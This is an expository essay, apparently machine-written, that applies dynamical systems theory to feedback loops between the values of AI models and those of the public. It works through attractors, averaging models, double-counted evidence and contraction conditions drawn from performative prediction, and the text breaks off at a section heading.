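# When Feedback Between AI Values and Public Values Has One Stable Outcome or Several

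## The feedback loop and what it means for it to have one attractor or several

AI language models acquire values from people, because developers train them on human writing and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. People who use the models for advice, drafting or argument in turn adopt some of the views they encounter, and the next generation of models learns from those same people. Over many generations of models, this creates a feedback loop between the models' values and the public's.

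Dynamical systems theory, the part of mathematics that studies what happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly, can be used to study where such a loop ends up. The loop may settle at the same values wherever it starts, or at values that depend on where it starts. In the second case, early models and early users have a lasting effect on what people value later.

### One round of the loop

A round of the feedback loop begins with training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers adjust it by preference training, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) breaks into three steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those choices. Finally, they train the language model to earn high predicted reward,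 with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training.

Randomised experiments reviewed in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggest that some people who use the finished model will revise their values. Developers later gather new text and new comparisons from this changed public and train the next model on them, which completes one round of the loop.

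The two influences form a loop because of a kind of double counting, which *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts at the centre of its account. Developers treat new human data as independent evidence of what people think, although the previous model helped to shape it, and users treat the model as an outside adviser, although it learned from them. Each side therefore mistakes its own earlier opinions, repeated by the other, for confirmation.

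In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle in an older technology, recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, the retrained system influences their next choices, and the cycle repeats without a natural end. They also note that researchers have no information about how often platforms retrain. A round is one retraining, so nobody outside the companies can reliably convert rounds into months.

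### Why the number of outcomes matters

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, treats those values as a target that already exists and only needs measuring. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with the system that is supposed to satisfy them. They conclude that alignment has to govern how preferences change. Someone who accepts their premise but not their conclusion can still ask the narrower question of whether "align the model with what people value" specifies a single target.

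If the feedback loop has one stable outcome, a first model that leans too far one way delays that outcome but doesn't change where the loop ends up in the long run. If the loop has several stable outcomes, two teams could start from slightly different models, fit the model to the public's values with equal care in every round, and finish with publics that hold opposed values. Each team could point to its public as evidence that its model fits.

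People's current values, the obvious target, are themselves a product of the rounds so far, and later rounds will change them unless they are already at an equilibrium. Having only one equilibrium doesn't make it a good one. Its position depends on how training distorts opinion and on what information reaches people from outside the loop. The distortion could be severe, or the information could be badly wrong.

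### An example loop

Suppose that a public divides over one question. Value A might be the view that a patient's own wishes should settle end-of-life care, and value B the view that the family's wishes should. The *value profile* is the state of the loop, meaning how support divides among the competing values; here one number is enough, the share x of the public that holds A. The *loop map* F is the rule that turns the profile before a round into the profile after it, x′. The example loop has this map:

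x′ = F(x) = (1 − k)[(1 − b)x + b g(x)] + k s

g(x) = x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

The term g(x) is the share of the model's answers that favour A. The *sharpening exponent* a sets how far the model exaggerates the majority in its data. At a = 1 the model reproduces the public's shares exactly, and above 1 it enlarges the larger share. Slocum and colleagues prove that, for two competing answers, ideal preference training gives each answer a weight equal to its probability under the reference model times a power of the share of raters who prefer it. When the reference model favours neither answer, these weights give g(x), with a equal to 1 divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

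*Reliance*, b, is the weight that people give to the model's output when they revise their values. The *anchor weight*, k, is the share of each new profile that comes from a source the loop does not change, such as independent experience or a fixed set of reference data. A's share of that anchor is s. One can also read the formula person by person. In each round, a fraction k of the public forms its view afresh from the anchor. Of the rest, a fraction b adopts the view in the model's output and the others keep the view they had.

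With x = 0.6, a = 2, b = 0.2, k = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the model's output is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692, so the model is 69% for A when the public is 60% for A. Blending the two gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.692 = 0.618. The anchor, which is split evenly, pulls this back slightly to 0.95 × 0.618 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.613. One round therefore moves the public just over one percentage point toward A. The share for A reaches 0.76 after ten rounds and 0.86 after twenty.

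The loop is an illustration built for this text and has not been fitted to data. Its four settings were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The exponent is milder than those that Slocum and colleagues' formula gives for commonly used penalties.

### Reading the map against the diagonal

A graph of the loop plots F(x) on the vertical axis against x on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line where the next profile equals the present one. Support for A grows in the next round where the curve lies above the diagonal and shrinks where it lies below. To follow the loop, one moves vertically from today's x to the curve, then horizontally to the diagonal, and repeats these two steps.

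With the settings above, the curve is a shallow S. It starts at 0.025, above the diagonal, and crosses below it at x = 0.118. It crosses back above at x = 0.5 and below again at x = 0.882, then ends at 0.975. Each crossing is a *fixed point*, a value profile that the loop map leaves unchanged.

Two of the three crossings, the profiles 0.118 and 0.882, are *attractors*, which are fixed points that the loop returns to after any small disturbance. The third, 0.5, is a fixed point but not an attractor, because a public divided exactly in half would stay that way, but a public at 0.51 drifts up towards 0.882 and one at 0.49 drifts down towards 0.118. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting profiles from which the loop reaches it. Profiles above 0.5 are in the basin of 0.882, and profiles below 0.5 are in the basin of 0.118.

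The *slope* of the loop, which is how far the next profile moves per unit of change in the present one, usually distinguishes attractors from the boundaries between them. ENPC's *Dynamical Systems*, a set of course pages from a French engineering school, states that a fixed point is stable if the size of the slope there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. In the example, the slope is 0.82 at both attractors, so a small gap from either one shrinks by nearly a fifth each round. At 0.5 the slope is 1.14, so a one-point lead grows to 1.14 points after one round and about 1.3 after two.

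The slope at a fixed point describes the loop's behaviour only near that point. QuantEcon's lecture *Dynamics in One Dimension* distinguishes local stability, where the loop returns to the fixed point from nearby starts, from global stability, where it returns from every start. Its example is a rule that squares a number at each step. Any start strictly between −1 and 1 leads to 0, but 1 is also a fixed point and larger numbers grow without limit, so 0 is locally but not globally stable. Likewise, showing that the public returns to its present values after small disturbances does not show that those are the only values at which it could rest.

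Between the two attractors, the curve is never more than 1.8 percentage points from the diagonal, so the profile changes little in any single round, even though the attractors are 76 points apart. The model and the public need not agree at a fixed point. At 0.882, for example, the model favours A in 98% of its answers, but the profile stays constant because the anchor's pull towards 0.5 exactly offsets the model's upward pull.

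### Three possible answers

Besides one attractor or several, the loop can have a *line of neutral fixed points*, meaning a continuous range of fixed points, none of which pulls the loop back. In the example, this happens when a = 1 and k = 0. The model then repeats the public's shares, nothing enters from outside, and the formula reduces to x′ = x, so every profile is a fixed point and the slope is 1 everywhere.

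The table compares the long-run effect of a single push against A under three settings, with b = 0.2 and s = 0.5 throughout.

| Settings | Answer | Profile before the push | Long run after a push of 0.05 | Long run after a push of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, k = 0.05 | one attractor | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| a = 1, k = 0 | line of neutral fixed points | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| a = 2, k = 0.05 | two attractors | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.118 |

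History matters both on a neutral line and with several attractors, but in different ways. On a neutral line, every push has a permanent effect equal to its size, so small pushes in one direction add up. With several attractors, the effect of a small push fades if the loop has time to recover before the next one. But the effect of a push across the boundary between basins grows. In the table, a shift of 0.40 ends as a shift of 0.76. So if a campaign or a flawed model release has no lasting effect, that is evidence against a neutral line but at best weak evidence against a second attractor.

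The published literature contains loops of each type, though not always under these names. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI system, which in turn averages its own past output with the public's beliefs. The paper shows that beliefs converge to a "unique consensus", but the consensus is unique only for a given starting point, as on a neutral line, so it is not a single attractor. It is a weighted average of the signals that people received at the start, and no information arrives afterwards. If everyone's first signal were shifted by some amount, the consensus would shift permanently by the same amount.

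In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a loop that can have one attractor, several, or something like a neutral line. Users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, developers retrain the model on the picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. If there is no outside data and all items differ in the features that users care about, any item with a large enough initial lead takes over completely, so there are as many attractors as items. If two items have identical features, nothing restores the balance after support moves from one to the other, so that pair behaves like a neutral line. The loop has one attractor if each round includes a large enough share of fixed reference data.

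A system that returns slowly to its only attractor can easily look as if it has a second one. Tomašev and colleagues model users whose personal assistants keep a running average of each user's past values and pull the user towards it, while the user also learns from surrounding conditions. When those conditions stop changing, the assistant catches up with the user and its pull falls to zero, so it doesn't affect the user's final values. Yet in a simulation of 150 steps with a sudden shock at step 30, they describe the strongly influenced population as trapped. For one user and one assistant, their equations with the paper's default settings imply that the user's distance from those final values halves about every 32 steps under weak influence and every 89 under strong influence. Under strong influence, more than a third of that distance would remain at the end of the run. Calling the population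 trapped is therefore fair for the 120 steps after the shock, but misleading about the long run.

A loop could also oscillate instead of settling. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this may happen when an assistant updates its picture of its user very rapidly. The example loop cannot oscillate, because its curve rises everywhere. A larger share today always leads to a larger share tomorrow than a smaller one would, so the profile keeps moving in one direction until it settles.

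### What the way of writing a loop can hide

Any model of such a loop has to simplify it, and some simplifications change the answer. The most common simplification is to track only the average opinion. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose circumstances favour the values +1 and −1. Without contact, each group settles at its own value. If each group is treated as a single point and the other group's pull has the same weight as local circumstances, their formula puts the groups at +1/3 and −1/3. With overwhelming contact, both end at 0. The average is 0 in every case, so someone tracking only the average could not tell a polarised society from a uniform one.

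Shares are better, since x = 0.5 at least records that half the public holds A, but they leave out how firmly people hold their views and who holds which. Preferences also have more than one level. Kanwal and Tran separate passing wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can change at different speeds and in different directions. If a loop records answers to only one question, those answers may settle while people's deeper commitments are still shifting, or shift while those commitments are settled.

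The example treats reliance as a constant, b, which is convenient but probably wrong. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant less as the gap grows between their values and its picture of them. At the default setting, the probability of use is 95% when the gap is 0.1 and 29% when it is 0.5. A constant b leaves out this limit on the feedback. It also leaves out what they call a trust trap, in which user and assistant agree closely and use stays high, but neither matches the world. However, if reliance varies, every assumed link between trust and agreement changes the shape of the curve, and with enough freedom in that link a modeller can produce or remove attractors without any evidence about people.

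The example also has a single model that serves everyone. If two communities of equal size each had their own model and their own copy of the loop, one could rest at 0.882 and the other at 0.118. The share across the whole population would then stay at 0.5, whereas in one shared loop even the smallest disturbance would move it away from 0.5. Models may also learn from each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves that a pair of interacting models converges to a unique stable point if the fraction of real data in training is high enough for both. The theorem gives no guarantee if only one of the models has enough real data. A loop with one model cannot represent these cases, but a loop with many models can exaggerate diversity if it treats systems with largely the same training data as independent.

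The example also assumes that the anchor lies outside the loop. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model so that institutions gradually follow the population's values. With no external change, users, assistants and institutions in this extension can rest at any value they share. The extended model therefore has a neutral line, whereas the original has one attractor, fixed by outside conditions. The two differ only in whether people change the conditions they learn from. Whether people change courts, schools or the press in this way is a hard factual question, and a modeller who fixes s assumes that they don't.

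The last major thing the example leaves out is chance. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, many users and one AI adviser estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements and from each other. The loop amplifies its own errors when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the number of users, the adviser's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the adviser. The group converged on a false value in all 15 of their simulated runs with a product of 1.1. Without noise, every measurement and belief is correct from the start, so the same loop looks harmless at any level of trust. A single noisy run is also misleading, because it shows one outcome but not how many others were possible.

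## Linear averaging: when the outcome is unique and when it depends on the start

The simplest loop maps are linear, meaning that every new opinion is a weighted average of existing ones. The example loop is linear at a = 1, where the model reproduces the public's shares. An averaging rule cannot have exactly two attractors, because if two profiles are fixed points, every mixture of them is too. A linear loop that settles therefore has either a single attractor or a line of neutral fixed points. Which it has depends on whether something outside the loop continually influences it.

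### DeGroot averaging

Most linear models of opinion descend from one that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. In each period, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, using weights that never change (Wolitzky 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*). If p(t) lists everyone's opinions in period t, the rule is p(t+1) = T p(t). The entry T_ij in the table T is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1.

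Suppose Ana gives Ben 10% of her weight and Ben gives Ana 30% of his. If Ana's opinion starts at 0.2 and Ben's at 0.8, their opinions move to 0.26 and 0.62 after one period and eventually converge to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Ana's starting opinion counts three times as much as Ben's because he gives her three times as much weight as she gives him.

A larger group also reaches consensus if each person's opinion can influence every other person through some chain of listeners, and if the opinions do not cycle. For example, two people who each adopt the other's last opinion would swap views forever.

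Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) point out in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* that DeGroot's averaging rule is a simple heuristic, not a method for drawing the best inference from evidence. People in DeGroot's model don't check whether two neighbours got their opinion from the same source. This makes the rule a natural starting point for modelling a loop in which people hear their own views back from a machine.

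### An AI system as one more member of the network

Acemoglu and colleagues add a single member to DeGroot's network, which they call the AI aggregator. Its output a(t) and the people's beliefs p_i(t) follow two rules:

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

a(t+1) = (1 − r) a(t) + r Σ_i α_i p_i(t)

Here β_i is person i's reliance on the AI, called b in the example loop. The *training weights* α_i add up to 1 and measure how strongly each person's beliefs are represented in the training data. They can differ because some groups write more, get more attention online, or receive extra weight from a platform. The *refresh rate* r is the share of the AI's output that comes from current beliefs rather than from its own past output. (The paper uses ρ for 1 − r, so a low ρ means fast updating.) Each person's starting belief is a noisy private signal about an unknown quantity.

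Their Proposition 1 gives conditions for consensus. The human network must satisfy DeGroot's conditions on its own. The AI must give some weight to current beliefs and some to its own past output. Nobody may rely completely on the AI, but at least one person must rely on it somewhat. The enlarged network then also satisfies DeGroot's conditions, so the people and the AI all converge on one value.

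Theorem 1 says what that value is:

consensus = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + Σ_j z_j), with z = r α (I − (I − D)T)⁻¹

In this formula, I is the identity matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of the reliances β_i. If we trace an opinion in the AI's output back to whoever supplied it, then to whoever supplied it to them, and so on, z_j is the average number of times we pass through person j before returning to the AI. People with a larger z_j have more influence on the consensus. If everyone has the same reliance b, the z_j add up to r/b, and the AI's initial output receives a weight of b/(r + b).

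### Why the consensus is not a single attractor

The paper's "unique consensus" is unique only for given starting beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues use the phrase to contrast their model with models of stubborn people, in which disagreement can last forever. Averaging makes the consensus depend on the starting beliefs. If every person and the AI already hold the same value c, all the weighted averages equal c and nothing changes. Every possible consensus is therefore a neutral fixed point, and together these points form a line.

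The smallest version of the loop has one public, with value profile x, and one model, whose output favours value A with share m:

x′ = (1 − b)x + b m

m′ = (1 − r)m + r x

In each round the public moves by b(m − x) and the model by r(x − m). Multiplying the first movement by r and the second by b gives two amounts that cancel, so the quantity r x + b m never changes. Meanwhile, the gap between x and m is multiplied by 1 − b − r each round, and it closes as long as b and r are above 0 and do not both equal 1. Once x and m are equal, the unchanged quantity determines where they meet:

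limit = (r x₀ + b m₀) / (r + b)

Suppose 40% of the public holds A at the start, the first model favours A in 80% of its answers, and reliance is 0.2. The limit is then 0.72 with a refresh rate of 0.05, 0.60 with a rate of 0.2, and 0.48 with a rate of 0.8. The refresh rate alone can therefore determine whether the same starting point leads to a clear majority for A or a narrow majority against it.

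A slowly updated model has more lasting influence on the public than a quickly updated one, because the public has time to move towards the model before the model moves towards the public. The first model's values carry 80% of the weight in the final outcome at r = 0.05, but only 20% at r = 0.8.

Later disturbances also have permanent effects, but the model's memory can reduce them. If a campaign shifts the public by 0.05 but leaves the model's output unchanged, the long-run profile shifts by 0.05 × r/(r + b), or 0.025 when r and b are equal. The profile would shift by the full 0.05 only if the campaign also shifted the model's output by 0.05.

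Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the AI starts with no opinions of its own. They give it what they call an uninformed seed, meaning that its first output is the average of people's starting beliefs, using the training weights. This leaves out one source of lasting influence. A real first model could reflect choices by its developers that the public never shared, as in the example with 0.4 and 0.8, and those choices would then receive the weight b/(r + b).

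### What the speed result is about

For its main result, the paper compares the accuracy of the consensus with that of the simple average of everyone's private signals, which is the best estimate available when all signals are equally good. The consensus is often less accurate than this average because people who get more attention have more than their share of influence.

Acemoglu and colleagues divide society into two islands, a majority and a minority, and assume that people are more likely to have links within their own island than across. They ask whether any training weights would bring the consensus closer to the benchmark than it would be without AI. The same weights must do this across a range of segregation levels and for every combination of reliance in the two groups, since a developer is unlikely to know either precisely. Theorem 2 gives a threshold for the refresh rate. When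 updating is slower than the threshold, a range of training weights meets this requirement. When it is faster, the set of weights that meet it has zero size, so it might contain an isolated value, but a developer could not expect to hit it.

In a made-up case that shows how this happens, the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links are ten times as likely within a group as between groups. The majority starts with a belief of 1 and the minority with a belief of 0, so the consensus equals the majority's total influence. The accurate answer is 0.667. Without AI, the group settles at 0.778, because majority members mostly hear each other. The table gives the consensus that Theorem 1 implies when the AI weights the two groups exactly by size.

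| Reliance on the AI | Slow refresh (r = 0.05) | Fast refresh (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both groups | 0.679 | 0.718 |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.6 in the minority | 0.726 | 0.836 |

The AI improves accuracy at either speed when reliance is equal. When reliance is unequal, the slow AI still helps, but the fast one makes accuracy worse than it would be without an AI. This happens because the minority listens closely to a system that mostly reflects majority opinion, while the majority barely listens to anyone else. A slow AI does less damage because it preserves more of its first output, which was a fair average of the original signals. Theorem 1 implies that the consensus approaches that first output as r approaches 0, for any network.

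The case for slow updating therefore depends on the first model. If that model is badly skewed, slow updating preserves the skew, as in the example that ended at 0.72. The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes a very segregated society. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range of segregation has to extend to the point where links are more than 40 times as likely within groups as between them. The paper describes this condition as sufficient but not necessary.

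Crossing the threshold changes how much each group influences where the loop ends up on its line of neutral fixed points. It does not change the number of attractors, because the loop has such a line on both sides of the threshold.

The same is true of the paper's other results. When both groups rely on the AI equally, training weights that favour the majority strongly enough always reduce accuracy. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, this happens when it gets more than 80% of the weight. Favouring the minority can help at moderate levels of segregation but not at very low or very high ones, at least when reliance is low. Using a separate AI for each topic, trained only on the group with first-hand information about that topic, gives better results on every topic than using no AI. However, in the model the uninformed group starts with a belief of zero and the correct answer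 is one, so accuracy improves whenever the informed group gains influence. On a question of values, people may disagree about which group is informed.

### A fixed outside influence gives one attractor

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, introduced what is now called the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which adds a constant outside influence to this kind of averaging. In the first period, outside conditions such as individual and group characteristics determine each person's opinion. In every later period, each person combines the group's previous opinions with a continuing pull from those same conditions. The starting opinions contribute less each period and eventually nothing, while the outside pull continues in every period. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which the weight of this pull goes to zero.

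In the example loop, the outside influence is the anchor, with weight k and position s:

x′ = (1 − k)[(1 − b)x + b m] + k s

m′ = (1 − r)m + r x

At a fixed point, the second equation requires m = x. The first then becomes x = (1 − k)x + k s, and for any k above 0 its only solution is x = s. Any positive anchor weight, however small, therefore replaces the line of neutral fixed points with a single attractor at s. The starting values of the public and the model affect only how long the loop takes to reach s.

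Convergence can be very slow. With k = 0.01 and b = r = 0.2, a deviation from s takes about 139 rounds to halve. The anchor acts directly only on the public, and the model keeps pulling the public back towards its older values. The next table shows the same start as before (x₀ = 0.4, m₀ = 0.8, b = 0.2) at three refresh rates.

| Refresh rate r | Limit with no anchor | Rounds for a deviation to halve with k = 0.01 |
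|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 355 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 139 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 86 |

In the middle row, where the anchor is evenly split at s = 0.5, the public is at 0.594 after ten rounds and 0.591 after twenty, so an observer would reasonably conclude that it had settled just below 0.6. After 139 rounds it would be near 0.55 and still falling. If each round is the release of a new generation of models, no observer is likely to see it settle. The starting point therefore matters in practice, even though in principle it does not affect where such a loop ends up.

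According to *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026), a connected network converges to a steady state if at least one person is anchored, however weakly, to a fixed inner opinion. The steady state is an average of the anchored people's inner opinions. If those opinions differ, it can include permanent disagreement, but it is still a single attractor because the group reaches the same pattern of disagreement from any start.

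This argument requires the anchor to be independent of the start, which isn't the case in some versions of the model. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses each person's opinion at the start of a discussion as their anchor. The final opinions are then weighted averages of the initial ones, so the outcome depends on the start even though the rule has only one fixed point for any given set of anchors. The anchor and the start can also be confused in Friedkin and Johnsen's own equations, because outside conditions determine both the initial opinions and the continuing pull.

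The anchor can also move. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a model of successive discussions, each of which starts from the final opinions of the last. If people are anchored to the opinions they hold at the start of each discussion, a whole discussion acts like one round of DeGroot averaging, and the line of neutral fixed points returns. The same could happen when a developer mixes "reference" data into every training run. That data is an anchor if it is a fixed collection, but it becomes part of the loop if the developer regularly replaces it with a new survey of public opinion.

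### A small bias can act as an anchor

A line of neutral fixed points requires exact averaging. In a DeGroot network where the weights each person receives also add up to 1, the group's average opinion stays constant. According to *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), language models that exchange opinions do not preserve this average, because each exchange shifts it slightly in one direction. The paper proves that any persistent upward bias, however small, eventually brings the group arbitrarily close to complete confidence in a claim, even a false one, and the starting opinions affect only how long this takes.

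In the example loop, a bias that closes a fixed small fraction of the remaining distance to x = 1 each round is mathematically the same as an anchor at s = 1. A loop with no outside information can therefore have a single attractor, at a position determined only by the bias. Such a bias seems to me more likely than perfect neutrality, which would require the model to have no bias on the question.

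 The next question is whether real language models average at all.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on networks of language-model agents. The agents tended to reach consensus, but DeGroot's formula did not predict which opinion they would converge on. With final opinions sorted into for, neutral and against, the formula picked the right category 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The agents talked only to each other, so the result does not rule out averaging in a loop that includes people, but it is evidence against using the exact formulas above as forecasts.

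### Double-counted evidence

An anchor also fails to erase the effect of the starting point if its weight k shrinks quickly enough. For example, if k starts at 0.2 and halves every round in a loop where the model copies the public exactly, about 65% of the initial deviation from s remains permanently, even though k never reaches zero. The starting point also has a lasting effect in the model of Qiu and colleagues, because its members become so confident that new evidence stops affecting their beliefs.

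Its N members, one AI adviser and N − 1 users, each measure the unknown quantity μ once per round. Each member keeps a private estimate, the average of their own measurements, and an aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with what they hear from others. Each belief has a *precision*, a measure of confidence that grows by one unit with every independent measurement. Members combine beliefs by weighting each one by its precision, and they add the precisions. They discount the precision of what they hear by a trust factor, which is λ₁ for the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ for each user's trust in the adviser.

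Adding precisions is correct only for independent sources, so the double counting described earlier inflates confidence. A user's confidence passes to the adviser, who adds up the discounted confidence of all N − 1 users and passes the total back. Two rounds of this multiply the existing confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the threshold for this product is 1. Below it, the double-counted confidence fades, new measurements keep their influence and the aggregate beliefs converge to the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates only at a steady rate.

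With 100 users and one adviser, the product exceeds 1 whenever both trust factors exceed 0.1. At 0.2 each, the product is 4 and confidence roughly doubles every round. After 20 rounds, each user is as confident as about a million independent measurements would justify, although the whole group has made only 2,020. Another measurement then barely changes anyone's belief, and the group's belief depends almost entirely on the noise in the first few rounds.

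A false belief can still be close to the truth, however. In this case, the group's typical error is less than a tenth that of one measurement, because even the first round pools many people's evidence. But by round 20, the group is as confident as it should be if its typical error were about a hundred times smaller than it is. A large error requires something the model excludes, such as early evidence that misleads everyone in the same direction.

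The threshold is also harder to cross than the figure of 0.1 suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to reduce their trust in each source as a group grows. If the adviser averaged its users' confidence instead of summing it, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂, so users would have to give the adviser's stated confidence more than full credit to cross the threshold. However, the appendix extends the result to trust that differs between people and changes slowly, provided that the sum of the users' products λ₁λ₂ stays above 1 by some fixed margin.

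The main theorem appears to contain a misprint. In the printed version, the private estimate has no chance of converging to μ above the threshold. But that estimate is an ordinary average of independent measurements, so it converges to μ however much people trust each other. The proof in Appendix B defines the error using the aggregate belief, which must be the intended quantity. The important step is showing that the variance of this error does not shrink to zero. The proof also includes the fact that the error has zero probability of being exactly zero at any given time, but this does not rule out convergence, because it is true of any average of such noisy measurements, including one that converges to the truth.

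Above the threshold, each run of the model ends at a different false value. The possible end points form a continuous range around μ, much like the random limit of a linear urn process. The outcome therefore depends on history, but the model does not have several attractors. No boundary separates starts that lead to one value from starts that lead to another, and slightly different early measurements produce a slightly different final belief. The results of many runs would spread smoothly around μ instead of clustering around two values, as they would in a loop with two attractors.

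## Testing for a single attractor with a contraction condition

Any anchor gives a linear loop a single attractor, but a curved loop needs an anchor strong enough to outweigh the amplification. In the example loop with a = 2 and k = 0.05, the anchor is too weak, so the loop has two attractors. A theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 gives a way to check whether an anchor is strong enough.

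### Why shrinking leaves one fixed point

A loop map is a *contraction* if there is a number q below 1 such that two profiles a distance d apart are never more than q × d apart after one round. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that the loop approaches it from every start. (The map must also keep every profile within the set of possible profiles, and that set must contain the limits of its own sequences. Shares from 0 to 1 meet both conditions.)

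There can't be two fixed points, because the loop map would leave both in place, but a contraction must shrink the distance between them. At least one does exist. If the first round moves any starting profile by d, the second moves it by at most qd, the third by at most q²d, and so on. These steps add up to at most d/(1 − q), so the profile converges to a point that the loop map leaves unchanged.

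The same sum limits how far away the attractor can be. If q is 0.96 and the next round moves the public by one percentage point, the attractor lies within 25 points of the present profile. This limit is loose, and a loop that passes the test may still be far from its attractor.

When a single number describes the profile, the best available q is the steepest slope of the loop map. In the example loop, the model's output curve g is steepest at x = 0.5, where its slope equals a. The steepest slope of the whole map is therefore

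(1 − k)(1 − b + ab)

With a = 2 and b = 0.2, this is 1.2(1 − k), which is below 1 when k is above 1/6. So the loop has one attractor, wherever the anchor lies, if more than a sixth of each new profile comes from the anchor. With an evenly split anchor this threshold is exact, because the loop has two attractors at any k below 1/6.

When k = 0.2 and s = 0.5, two publics that start at 0.10 and 0.90 move to 0.166 and 0.834 after one round, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.668. The gap shrinks more slowly near the middle, where the slope is 0.96 and each round removes only 4% of it.

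The required anchor weight rises quickly with the sharpening exponent. At the same reliance of 0.2, a model with a = 10 would need an anchor weight above 64% to satisfy the contraction condition.

### Performative prediction: the test for retraining in general

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) applies Banach's theorem to any model that developers retrain on data the model has influenced. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

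A list of parameters, θ, describes the model. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that people produce once the developer has released model θ. Retraining then picks the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on those data:

G(θ) = the model that minimises average loss on D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if G(θ) = θ, meaning that it is a fixed point of retraining. The developer could release it, collect new data, retrain, and get the same model back.

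Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. The table explains the three constants. The "pull" of training is the gradient of the loss, which determines how strongly and in what direction training would change the parameters.

| Constant | What it measures | For a model trained on human values |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ε | How far the data move per unit change in the model | How closely people's writing and judgements follow the model, which depends on how many use it and how much they rely on it |
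| Smoothness, β | How much the pull of training changes per unit change in the data | How strongly a change in human judgements steers the next model |
| Strong convexity, γ | How fast the pull grows as the model moves away from the best fit | How firmly training holds the model in place, including any penalty for leaving a fixed reference model |

If a developer could release either of two models a distance d apart, the resulting data would differ by at most εd. (Perdomo and colleagues measure this difference by the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by shifting probability.) The pull on any given model would then differ by at most βεd between the two sets of data. Each retrained model is at the point where the pull on its own data is zero, and the pull grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from that point. The two retrained models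 can therefore be at most βεd/γ apart. If the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model.

The example loop fits this framework. Let θ be the share of value A that a model has learned, and suppose that the data people produce after its release average 0.8θ + 0.2g(θ). The developer minimises the squared error ½(θ − z)² on each data point z, plus a penalty ½λ(θ − s)² for moving away from a fixed reference s. The formula for F gives the best fit, with k = λ/(1 + λ). The sensitivity is 1.2, β is 1 and γ is 1 + λ, so ρ = 1.2/(1 + λ) = 1.2(1 − k). The loop meets the contraction condition if λ is above 0.2, or equivalently if k is above 1/6.

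This works only because s stays fixed. If the developer instead penalises distance from the previous model, the steepest slope becomes (1.2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is above 1 however large λ is. Such a penalty slows the loop but does not move its fixed points. A developer who uses a large λ may therefore see small, smooth changes between releases even though the second attractor remains.

Passing the test does not guarantee an outcome close to what people would have valued without the model. In one example by Perdomo and colleagues, people lean towards an answer by an amount μ on their own, and the model's prediction θ adds εθ to that lean. Retraining leads to θ = μ/(1 − ε). If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, successive models predict 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching about 0.267, which is a third more than people would lean without the model. The model with the lowest loss on the data it causes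 predicts 0.4, because pushing people further makes them more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model produces never give its developer a reason to change it.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fit AI values poorly. One is that the distribution map has no memory, so a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But many people keep views they formed under earlier models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to work by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj that allows for this history and still proves convergence under a generalised sensitivity condition.

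The other assumption is that small changes in the model cause proportionately small changes in the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the framework to repeated preference training, with the reward model as θ. A slight change in the reward model can greatly change the language model trained against it, and therefore the outputs that people judge next. The sensitivity ε may then have no useful upper limit, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

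### Several developers at once

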